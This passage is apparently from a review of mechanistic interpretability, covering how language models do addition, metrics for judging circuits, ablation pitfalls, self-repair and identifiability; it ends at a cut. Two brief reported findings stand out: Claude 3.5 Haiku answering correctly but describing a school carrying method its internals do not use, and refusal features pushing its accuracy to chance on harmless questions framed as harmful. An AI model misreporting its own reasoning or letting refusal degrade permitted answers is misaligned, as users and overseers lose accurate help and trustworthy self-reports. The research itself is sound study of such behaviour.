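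Nikankin and colleagues then looked inside the MLP layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, and many plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic, and they argue that the model answers by combining many of them.

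Crude rules can together single out one number. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 165, a third promotes even results, and a fourth promotes results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. (Only the first rule is from the study; the others are hypothetical.) Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all four.

To test the idea, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that labels a neuron with a heuristic if the problems that most activate the neuron overlap enough with those the heuristic should cover. It labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They then ablated all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. Other heuristics still supported the right answer,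 so they also ablated neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same problem. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating equally many neurons from heuristics that don't apply. The labels are also fairly stable across problem formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports high agreement between the heuristics that neurons follow in symbols, word problems and code in three Llama models, though less for division.

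The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find too few heuristic neurons for the problems that Llama3-8B gets wrong, but those problems had more of them on average than the problems it gets right, although the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. A list of labels also doesn't explain why so many separate effects usually add up to the right number.

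### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first explored how the models represent single numbers and then brought in an algorithm from earlier work, so only the second half of their study is top-down.

In GPT-J, they found that part of a number's activation grows steadily with the number, while other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They proposed the formula

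activation(a) ≈ C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each period T gives a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that word for the whole structure.

They tested the formula by patching, running the model on a sum with a different first number and replacing that number's activation with the one the formula gives for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything. The formula did less well on multiplication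 by 1.5 and on whole-number division, where the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

They proposed an algorithm called the Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described in 2023 in tiny transformers trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. The algorithm represents each number as an angle on each of several circles, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Take 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36°. The number 36 is at 6 × 36° = 216° and 59 is at 9 × 36° = 324°. The total is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or five steps, so the answer ends in 5. The other circles supply the rest of the information needed to find the sum.

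In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of the total, as combinations of straight lines and waves with the same four periods. When these modelled inputs replaced the real ones, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

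The central step is missing, however. To add two angles, a network could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J carries out this calculation. They still consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. This goes too far, because a model that found the sum in some other way and stored it in its usual format for numbers would also have a helix for the sum. They do concede that the Clock may be one of several methods in use, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has less effect. Even for the tiny transformers, other researchers proposed a rival algorithm called the Pizza, although *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that the two are versions of a single mechanism.

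### Two paths in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, which traces how features lead to one answer, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To label the features, they plotted each one's activity over the same 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used.

The graph splits into two paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit, but does so exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

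The best evidence for the "6 + 9" feature comes from text that contains no explicit sum. The feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model must predict the year of publication. The journal's numbering implies 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. They don't know how the model recognises that such a text requires addition.

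They also asked Claude how it got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it does not match the graph.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The disagreement between Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark can't be due to the choice of models, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of what the three teams observed is in fact compatible:

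| What the model needs to know about 36 + 59 | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last digit | Neurons for results with a certain remainder | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | A "6 + 9" feature, then "ends in 5" |
| The rough size | Neurons for results in a certain range | A circle with period 100 and a straight line | A "near 92" feature |

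A neuron that responds to one direction on the circle with period 10 is most active for numbers with certain last digits, and someone who examined only that neuron would reasonably call it a heuristic. The dispute is also partly about words. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. It lists a 2024 finding of wave-like number features as evidence for heuristics, but Kantamneni and Tegmark base their algorithm on the same kind of feature.

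The teams do disagree about how the parts are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, whereas the Clock requires neurons to work together systematically.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) addressed this question by grouping neurons according to whether their activity depends on the units, tens or hundreds digits of a problem, then patching one group at a time. For example, the correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578. Patching in the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

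Baeumel and colleagues then examined the 20 most digit-sensitive neurons per group in each of ten layers. Many followed heuristics like those in the 2024 study, and the heuristic usually suited the group. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits, but they call this analysis small and preliminary. The groups are also very large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

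In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of organisation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Using distributed alignment search (DAS), the top-down method that looks for a variable in a learned subspace, they found that the model combines the month and the number in the MLP of layer 18. Language models represent the months in a circle, but the circle does not appear at the relevant position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to combine the two by moving six places around it.

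They therefore tested a different algorithm, in which the model adds 8 (for August) and 6 as ordinary numbers and later converts 14 into February. They copied the subspace for the answer from questions about months into plain addition problems. In over 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that write to this subspace and found 28, or 0.2% of the layer. Ablating them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86%. Each of the 28 is active at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to a circle with the same period. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the sum's place on the circle. Two of the neurons, for instance, encode whether a sum is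 odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

Each of these neurons looks like one of the heuristics in the 2024 study, but groups of them compute the sum's remainder for each period. The heuristics and the circles therefore seem to be largely the same mechanism described at two levels, at least in this layer of this model. The phrase "bag of heuristics" understates how well the neurons are coordinated, but nobody has shown that they add angles as the Clock does.

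Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two quantities, which hints at how the model could compute the products that the trigonometric identity requires. On the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one quantity from each of the two inputs. But on plain addition, both quantities mix the inputs in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues had to strengthen the circular features tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

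It is less clear how Claude fits in. Its two paths resemble the long and short periods in Llama, but its features come from a transcoder, and nobody has checked whether they correspond to groups of neurons like these. Models may also use more than one method at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a related task. Heuristics explained the models' answers on that task better than the alternatives did, but this result did not rule out exact computation.

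### What each approach can miss

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that bottom-up work is never free of assumptions, and the addition studies show why. Nikankin and colleagues listed the heuristics by eye before the program looked for them, and they acknowledge that this builds in human ideas. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people count in base ten.

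The *Framework* paper also warns that a complete description of the parts may not explain what they do. Neuroscientists hoped that detailed maps of the brain's wiring would reveal how it produces cognition, but the results were disappointing. One reason was that the brain's parts seldom match its functions one to one. The same is true of addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Several neurons together compute one remainder, and many of the same neurons are used for calculations with months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain sums. A theory can help researchers interpret such parts. They had long known which brain circuits take part in understanding speech, but made better sense of those circuits only after proposing the steps that the task requires.

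Top-down work has the opposite weakness, since it can find only what somebody thought to propose. For addition, most people would first propose the school method of carrying. Claude's own explanation also describes carrying, but the graph shows a different method. Before seeing the graph, few people would have proposed a model that combines "near 92" with "ends in 5".

The *Framework* paper recommends asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, if it were. By this standard, fitting a helix to shuffled numbers was a useful check on the helix. Finding a helix for the sum was a weak test of the Clock, because the helix would probably have appeared even if the model did not use the Clock.

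The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) make a broader case for combining methods in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI, where researchers choose a separate technique for each situation. One technique might identify which parts of an input most influenced a decision, and another what a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be approved. They accept that these answers are useful, but argue that no collection of them explains how the system works as a whole or predicts what it will do in new situations.

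Kästner and Crook propose to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Biologists look for patterns, break a system into functions, locate the parts responsible and manipulate them experimentally, and each step guides the others. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A technique that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to understand and predict.

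The study of months in Llama follows this pattern. A top-down search found the right layer. The circle appeared late, which counted against the first hypothesis, and a bottom-up study of neurons then identified a mechanism that the search could not have found. Kästner and Crook also hope that such work can explain a whole system, which the Llama study doesn't show.

They admit that their approach takes more time and labour. AI agents have begun to do some of this work, as in Tigges and colleagues' study of Qwen neurons. But each of the agents' descriptions covered a single neuron, and proposing how a large group of neurons carries out an algorithm is harder.

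### Wrong answers under a harmful framing

A November 2025 Anthropic study combines the two approaches on a behaviour with no textbook algorithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the researchers' two-choice questions. When the researchers began each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

They considered three explanations:

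- **The model no longer recognises the right answer.** A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so this can explain few of the errors.
- **The model selects the right answer and a later layer reverses the choice.** Earlier work had identified attention heads that pick out the correct option. If this explanation were right, those heads would still attend mainly to the right answer. Instead, they often attended more to the wrong one.
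- **Refusal features interfere with the heads.** The researchers found a feature, active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else, that makes these heads attend less to text the model has marked as harmful. Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the input to some of the heads in the middle layers worked equally well.

The researchers began with hypotheses and an idea of where to look, but they found the particular feature by examining how features interact inside the heads. They also found that the refusal feature works through the features that detect harm. It has almost no direct interaction with the feature for correct answers, contrary to what one might naturally guess.

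The model's accuracy was 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to 0%. The result therefore does not show that the model is hiding the answer on purpose, and it fits better with the researchers' observation that the two answers end up receiving similar amounts of attention.

Part of the mechanism also remains unexplained. If marking the right answer as harmful drives attention away from it, suppressing the harm feature there should solve the problem, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening the feature on the wrong answer did help, raising accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm through several features spread over many layers, or that their features miss part of the computation. They present the work as preliminary and don't know where the behaviour comes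 from. The base model, which hasn't had the further training that turns it into an assistant, answers all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful framing.

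## Does reproducing a behaviour show that the mechanism was found?

Most of the evidence for the circuits described so far comes from experiments in which researchers ablate or restore parts of a network and see whether a behaviour survives. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues sets out what these experiments can measure, and several other studies have found ways their results can mislead.

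### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A set of parts S is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything else. S is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and specific if ablating it has little effect on other behaviours. Barez and colleagues give a formula for each:

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(full model)

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full model)

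specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

M is the average performance on a behaviour, measured for instance by a logit difference. The effect of ablating S is the absolute change in M.

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.5. It falls to 2.8 when researchers ablate everything except S, and to 1.4 when they ablate only S. Sufficiency is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and necessity is 1 − 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.6. Ablating S reduces the logit difference by 3.5 − 1.4 = 2.1. If it also has effects of 0.6 and 0.3 on two control behaviours, specificity is 2.1 / (2.1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.7.

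Unlike the faithfulness formula in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the sufficiency formula does not subtract the score of an empty circuit. If the model still has a logit difference of 0.5 with everything ablated, an empty circuit has a sufficiency of 0.14. Specificity depends on the choice of control behaviours. Adding a third one with an effect of 1.2 would lower specificity from 0.7 to 0.5 without changing S.

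The three scores can differ widely for the same set. If either of two mechanisms can produce a behaviour alone, each is fully sufficient but neither is necessary. The embedding is necessary for nearly everything a language model does, but it is sufficient for very little and is not specific to any behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

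### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues propose to judge interpretability methods on five dimensions. The three scores above belong to the one they call causal validity.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the effects |
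| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs |

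Two of these terms have other meanings in most papers on circuits. Attribution faithfulness here is about the scores that a search method gives to individual parts, not the output of a whole circuit. Completeness here is about how much of a behaviour the parts explain, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test measures something else.

The survey's proposal addresses common faults in published work, such as incompatible measures, favourable examples and missing baselines. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report all five dimensions, including failures, and to compare each circuit with same-sized random sets of parts. They admit that other formulas may be as good as theirs, that the threshold for success often has no theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation may be impractical for large models. They add that studies with human participants are slow and subjective, and that results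 depend on the task, since a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.

Many of these measures rely on ablation, so they also depend on how researchers carry it out.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method for three published circuits: one for the two-person task (IOI), one that completes Python documentation, and one for facts about sports players. Small, reasonable-looking changes often altered the faithfulness scores significantly. They conclude that a score depends on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

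One such choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. The IOI circuit specifies which heads pass information to which, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads, so the remaining heads could still exchange information along connections outside the circuit. Ablating the edges outside the circuit removes those connections too, which makes it a stricter test.

The replacement values determine what the circuit has to supply. If they are averages over similar sentences, the circuit only needs to supply what varies between those sentences. Zeros also remove what the sentences share, so the circuit must supply that too. Miller and colleagues make the strong claim that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

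In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give figures for four IOI circuits. For ablation, they used averages over three-name sentences, values from a single three-name sentence, and constants learned through optimal ablation, which trains them to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

| IOI circuit | Averages | Single sentence | Learned constants |
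|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

When the ablation uses averages, the 26 heads come much closer to the full model's score of 1 than the Edge Pruning circuit does. The Edge Pruning circuit is almost perfect when the ablation uses values from a single sentence instead, and the 26 heads come last. The order can therefore reverse when only the ablation changes. The table doesn't show which search method is best, because the circuits differ greatly in size.

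Researchers also choose which parts to leave running in every test. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a study of garden-path sentences, left the embedding and first-layer features intact in its tests of one Pythia model. When the study lowered its threshold to admit more features, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and sometimes moved away from it. The score for a circuit of one size can therefore be a poor guide to the scores of slightly larger or smaller circuits.

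### Sufficient sets with no path from input to output

An ablation can itself produce the answer. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports a clear case in flyvis, a network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 64 cell types and 604 types of connection between them, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in film clips.

Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's output with all other connections ablated. Each set was tested on eight clips of moving stripes. A set passed a clip if its output direction was within 45° of the full model's, the strength was between half and twice the full model's, and the network's activity stayed within bounds. Passing six clips counted as success.

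When the ablated connections carried their average signal, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the part that reads out the motion, so they could not have carried any information about the clip from input to output. The information came from the averages, which Dhawan had computed on the same clip that the network was supposed to interpret. When the ablated connections were set to zero instead, no set of up to 60 connections succeeded in any of the ten models.

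The remedy was to compute the averages on clips with other directions of motion. When Dhawan tested this on single connections, about 16 of the 20 most important stayed the same. The leak therefore distorts the ranking of individual connections much less than it distorts a test that ablates nearly everything. Wang and colleagues had avoided a similar leak by averaging over sentences with three different names.

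A separate problem was that the score at first had no upper limit. A set of connections passed if it kept more than 80% of the model's output on one clip. The search found sets of two to eight connections that passed, but their output was often far from the model's, in some cases more than 1,000 times as large. They reproduced the model's output on at most two of the eight clips. Setting both a lower and an upper limit on the output removes such sets.

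Dhawan also showed that importance scores apply only to the type of ablation they were computed for. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates computed for zero ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the true effects of mean ablation, compared with 0.872 for estimates computed for mean ablation. Both sets of estimates identified the most important connections well, so the mismatch mainly affected the size of the estimates and the ranking of less important connections.

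The fly-vision result may not apply to every search on language models. Some of these searches, including the one Zhang and colleagues ran with EAP-IG, delete parts that have become disconnected, so they would not return a set with no path from input to output. But even when a circuit has such a path, part of its score can still come from information in the replacement values, and checking for a path would not reveal that.

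### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would naturally tend to preserve more of the behaviour, and measured two things for each circuit:

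- **Faithfulness**, on 100 prompts: how close the circuit's predictions are to the model's, measured with the KL divergence under a chosen type of ablation.
- **Behaviour**, on 100 other prompts: how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, always under resampling ablation. (On the greater-than task, any year later than the start year counts.)

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour has the better faithfulness score.

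They first studied pairs of circuits that no search method had produced. They took published circuits for four tasks in language models and replaced anywhere from one part to three-quarters of the parts with others. With resampling ablation in both measurements, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. When they computed faithfulness with zero ablation, the rate on the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse in behaviour. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of the pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

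They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task. The table gives the results for the language-model tasks, all obtained with resampling ablation. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that learns masks for edges.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
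| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

These rates are high, but the losses are small. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three different sources of replacement values, so a loss of one point means three different answers out of 300, and some of the misrankings may be due to chance. The two measurements can also disagree because a tiny change in the predictions can flip a close answer, while a large change may flip none. The losses of 25 points under zero ablation are much harder to dismiss.

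Geng and colleagues describe a problem they call context distortion. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive inputs they would not receive in the intact model. One circuit may reproduce the behaviour better than another on these inputs without being closer to what the model normally does.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the original signals to some of the ablated connections and left both circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that put the circuits in the right order when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of ablated inputs was enough, and these were often just the inputs to one component.

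The search tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, looking for a reversal. The result is therefore good evidence that the altered context contributes to misranking, but it doesn't show that restoring signals is a better way to score circuits in general. Geng and colleagues accept this and offer the procedure only as a diagnosis, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

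A more basic weakness is that they too measure behaviour under ablation. They concede that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the model's mechanism. In their tests on the ten InterpBench networks, whose mechanisms are known, the known circuits gave the network's answer on 97.3% to 100% of the test, depending on the network. EAP-IG's circuits of the same size did at least as well on all ten, averaging 99.7% or more. A circuit can therefore score higher than the true mechanism on this measure, although EAP-IG's circuits may have contained much of that mechanism.

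### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score means little without a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower.
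- **Independence:** after the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the network's score should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they add random paths to the circuit and then remove edges from those.

They applied the tests to six known circuits:

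| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures on minimality were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the edges in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Some surplus edges were to be expected in the IOI circuit because of how Conmy and colleagues had converted the classes of heads into a list of edges.

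Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but does not measure by how much. A circuit passes either test unless the data show a difference, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

An easier test compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. So although these two circuits failed the strict tests, they are not arbitrary selections. They contain parts that matter, but they are incomplete and include unnecessary parts.

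The results on necessity were harder to interpret. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained transformers did more damage than knocking out a random set of the same size from the rest of the network. But for IOI and greater-than, it also did more damage than knocking out the entire model, though only when the replacement values came from comparison prompts. With those values, a fully knocked-out model gives its output for the comparison prompt, and knocking out only part of the model can move the output even further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

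### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important part look dispensable. The three name movers in the IOI circuit have a necessity of only 0.05 by the formula above, because ablating them causes backup heads to compensate, an effect called self-repair.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout in training caused self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer while a model was recalling facts, another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. If these layers lower the score by less after an ablation has already reduced it, the score partly recovers even though no other component has taken over the function of the ablated part.

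These examples come from chosen tasks, but self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports measurements of individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data. The method compares what a head contributed directly to a token's logit with how far the logit falls without it:

self-repair = direct contribution lost − fall in the logit

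Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5. The rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. This self-repair is imperfect, but it occurs for many heads in the later layers, across model sizes and families.

Self-repair occurs even for heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final normalisation and the conversion to logits. Normalisation can compensate on its own, because if ablating a head shortens the residual stream vector, normalisation scales up everything that is left. Self-repair therefore does not always show that the network has a spare mechanism.

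A model may therefore use a part that has a low necessity score. Path patching gives a better indication of whether it does, because it prevents other heads from compensating. Researchers can also ablate the suspected backups together with the part, but only if they know where the backups are.

### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

Circuit researchers usually choose tasks that the model nearly always gets right, so a circuit can score well on average even if it solves the task differently from the model. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement between circuit and model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

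GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts and reproduce none of its errors. The four circuits in the table of IOI circuits above came fairly close to this. Under mean ablation, they agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Guessing between the two names would have reproduced half of the errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of them, despite its faithfulness of 0.956.

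On a set of school science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The model was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to search for the circuit, so a shortage of errors in the search is unlikely to explain the gap.

Circuits may also reproduce errors less often than right answers because the errors are close calls that any disturbance could flip. To check this, Zhang and colleagues matched right and wrong answers by how narrowly the model had chosen them. Close calls explained much of the gap on some of the science questions. In one Llama circuit, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for errors. Close calls explained very little of the gap on IOI, where the manual circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the matched errors.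 Under mean ablation, however, an EAP-IG circuit for Python documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers.

They tried several remedies on IOI, with these results under mean ablation:

| Remedy | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Give errors half the total weight in ACDC's search | 9.3% → 37.0% | 98.7% → 91.0% |
| Run ACDC on 500 errors and 500 right answers | 9.3% → 44.2% | 98.7% → 91.4% |
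| Add heads at particular positions to Wang and colleagues' circuit | 14.2% → 75.1% | 99.3% → 98.9% |

Learned replacement constants, which are meant to disturb the circuit as little as possible, did not help here. With them, the manual circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the errors.

Adding heads worked best by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues chose 63 combinations of head and position because they helped to reproduce errors, so we would expect some improvement, but the figures in the table come from prompts not used in the selection. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

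The added heads also help explain why the model sometimes answers wrongly. Given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it answers "Courtney". Some of the added heads pass information about the object, here the bone, to the S-inhibition heads. These heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but they do so less effectively when they receive this information.

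Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 137 errors that the extended circuit newly reproduced. Copying only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of them. When they replaced the information about the object with information from the word "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107. The procedure Wang and colleagues described uses only the names, so it gives no reason to expect that the object could change the answer.

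## Could a different explanation fit the same evidence?

On the InterpBench networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found scored at least as well as the mechanism the developers had built in. When two different circuits pass the same tests, the tests give no reason to call either one *the* mechanism. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. A quantity is identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would determine a single value for it.

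Suppose someone can observe only the sum of two numbers, and the sum is always 10. More observations won't help them tell whether the first number is 3 or 7, because every pair that adds up to 10 fits the data equally well. They could find out by measuring the first number directly.

Maxime Méloux and others at Université Grenoble Alpes apply the idea to neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A researcher has to choose which explanations to allow, which experiments they must predict, and how to measure the error D of a prediction. The score of an explanation e is then

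L(e) = average over experiments q of D(network's result on q, e's prediction for q)

and e is identifiable if no other allowed explanation has an equally low score. The answer therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network.

### Two circuits for one gate

The Grenoble group gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, which each copy X. The output is A OR B, so it always equals X.

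Ablating B means setting it to 0. The output is then A OR 0, which still equals X, so the circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. The circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both are also perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the only full description of the network, and leaves a tie between A and B.

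Interventions on single nodes break the tie:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a circuit without B were correct, changing B would have no effect, but the last column shows that it does. With only the first two columns, researchers could justifiably report that either pathway is enough, but not that the network uses A.

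When at least one allowed explanation fits perfectly, adding experiments can only reduce the number that do. In this example, it was obvious which experiments to add. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only on certain inputs, so finding the right interventions is most of the difficulty.

### Searching a whole network

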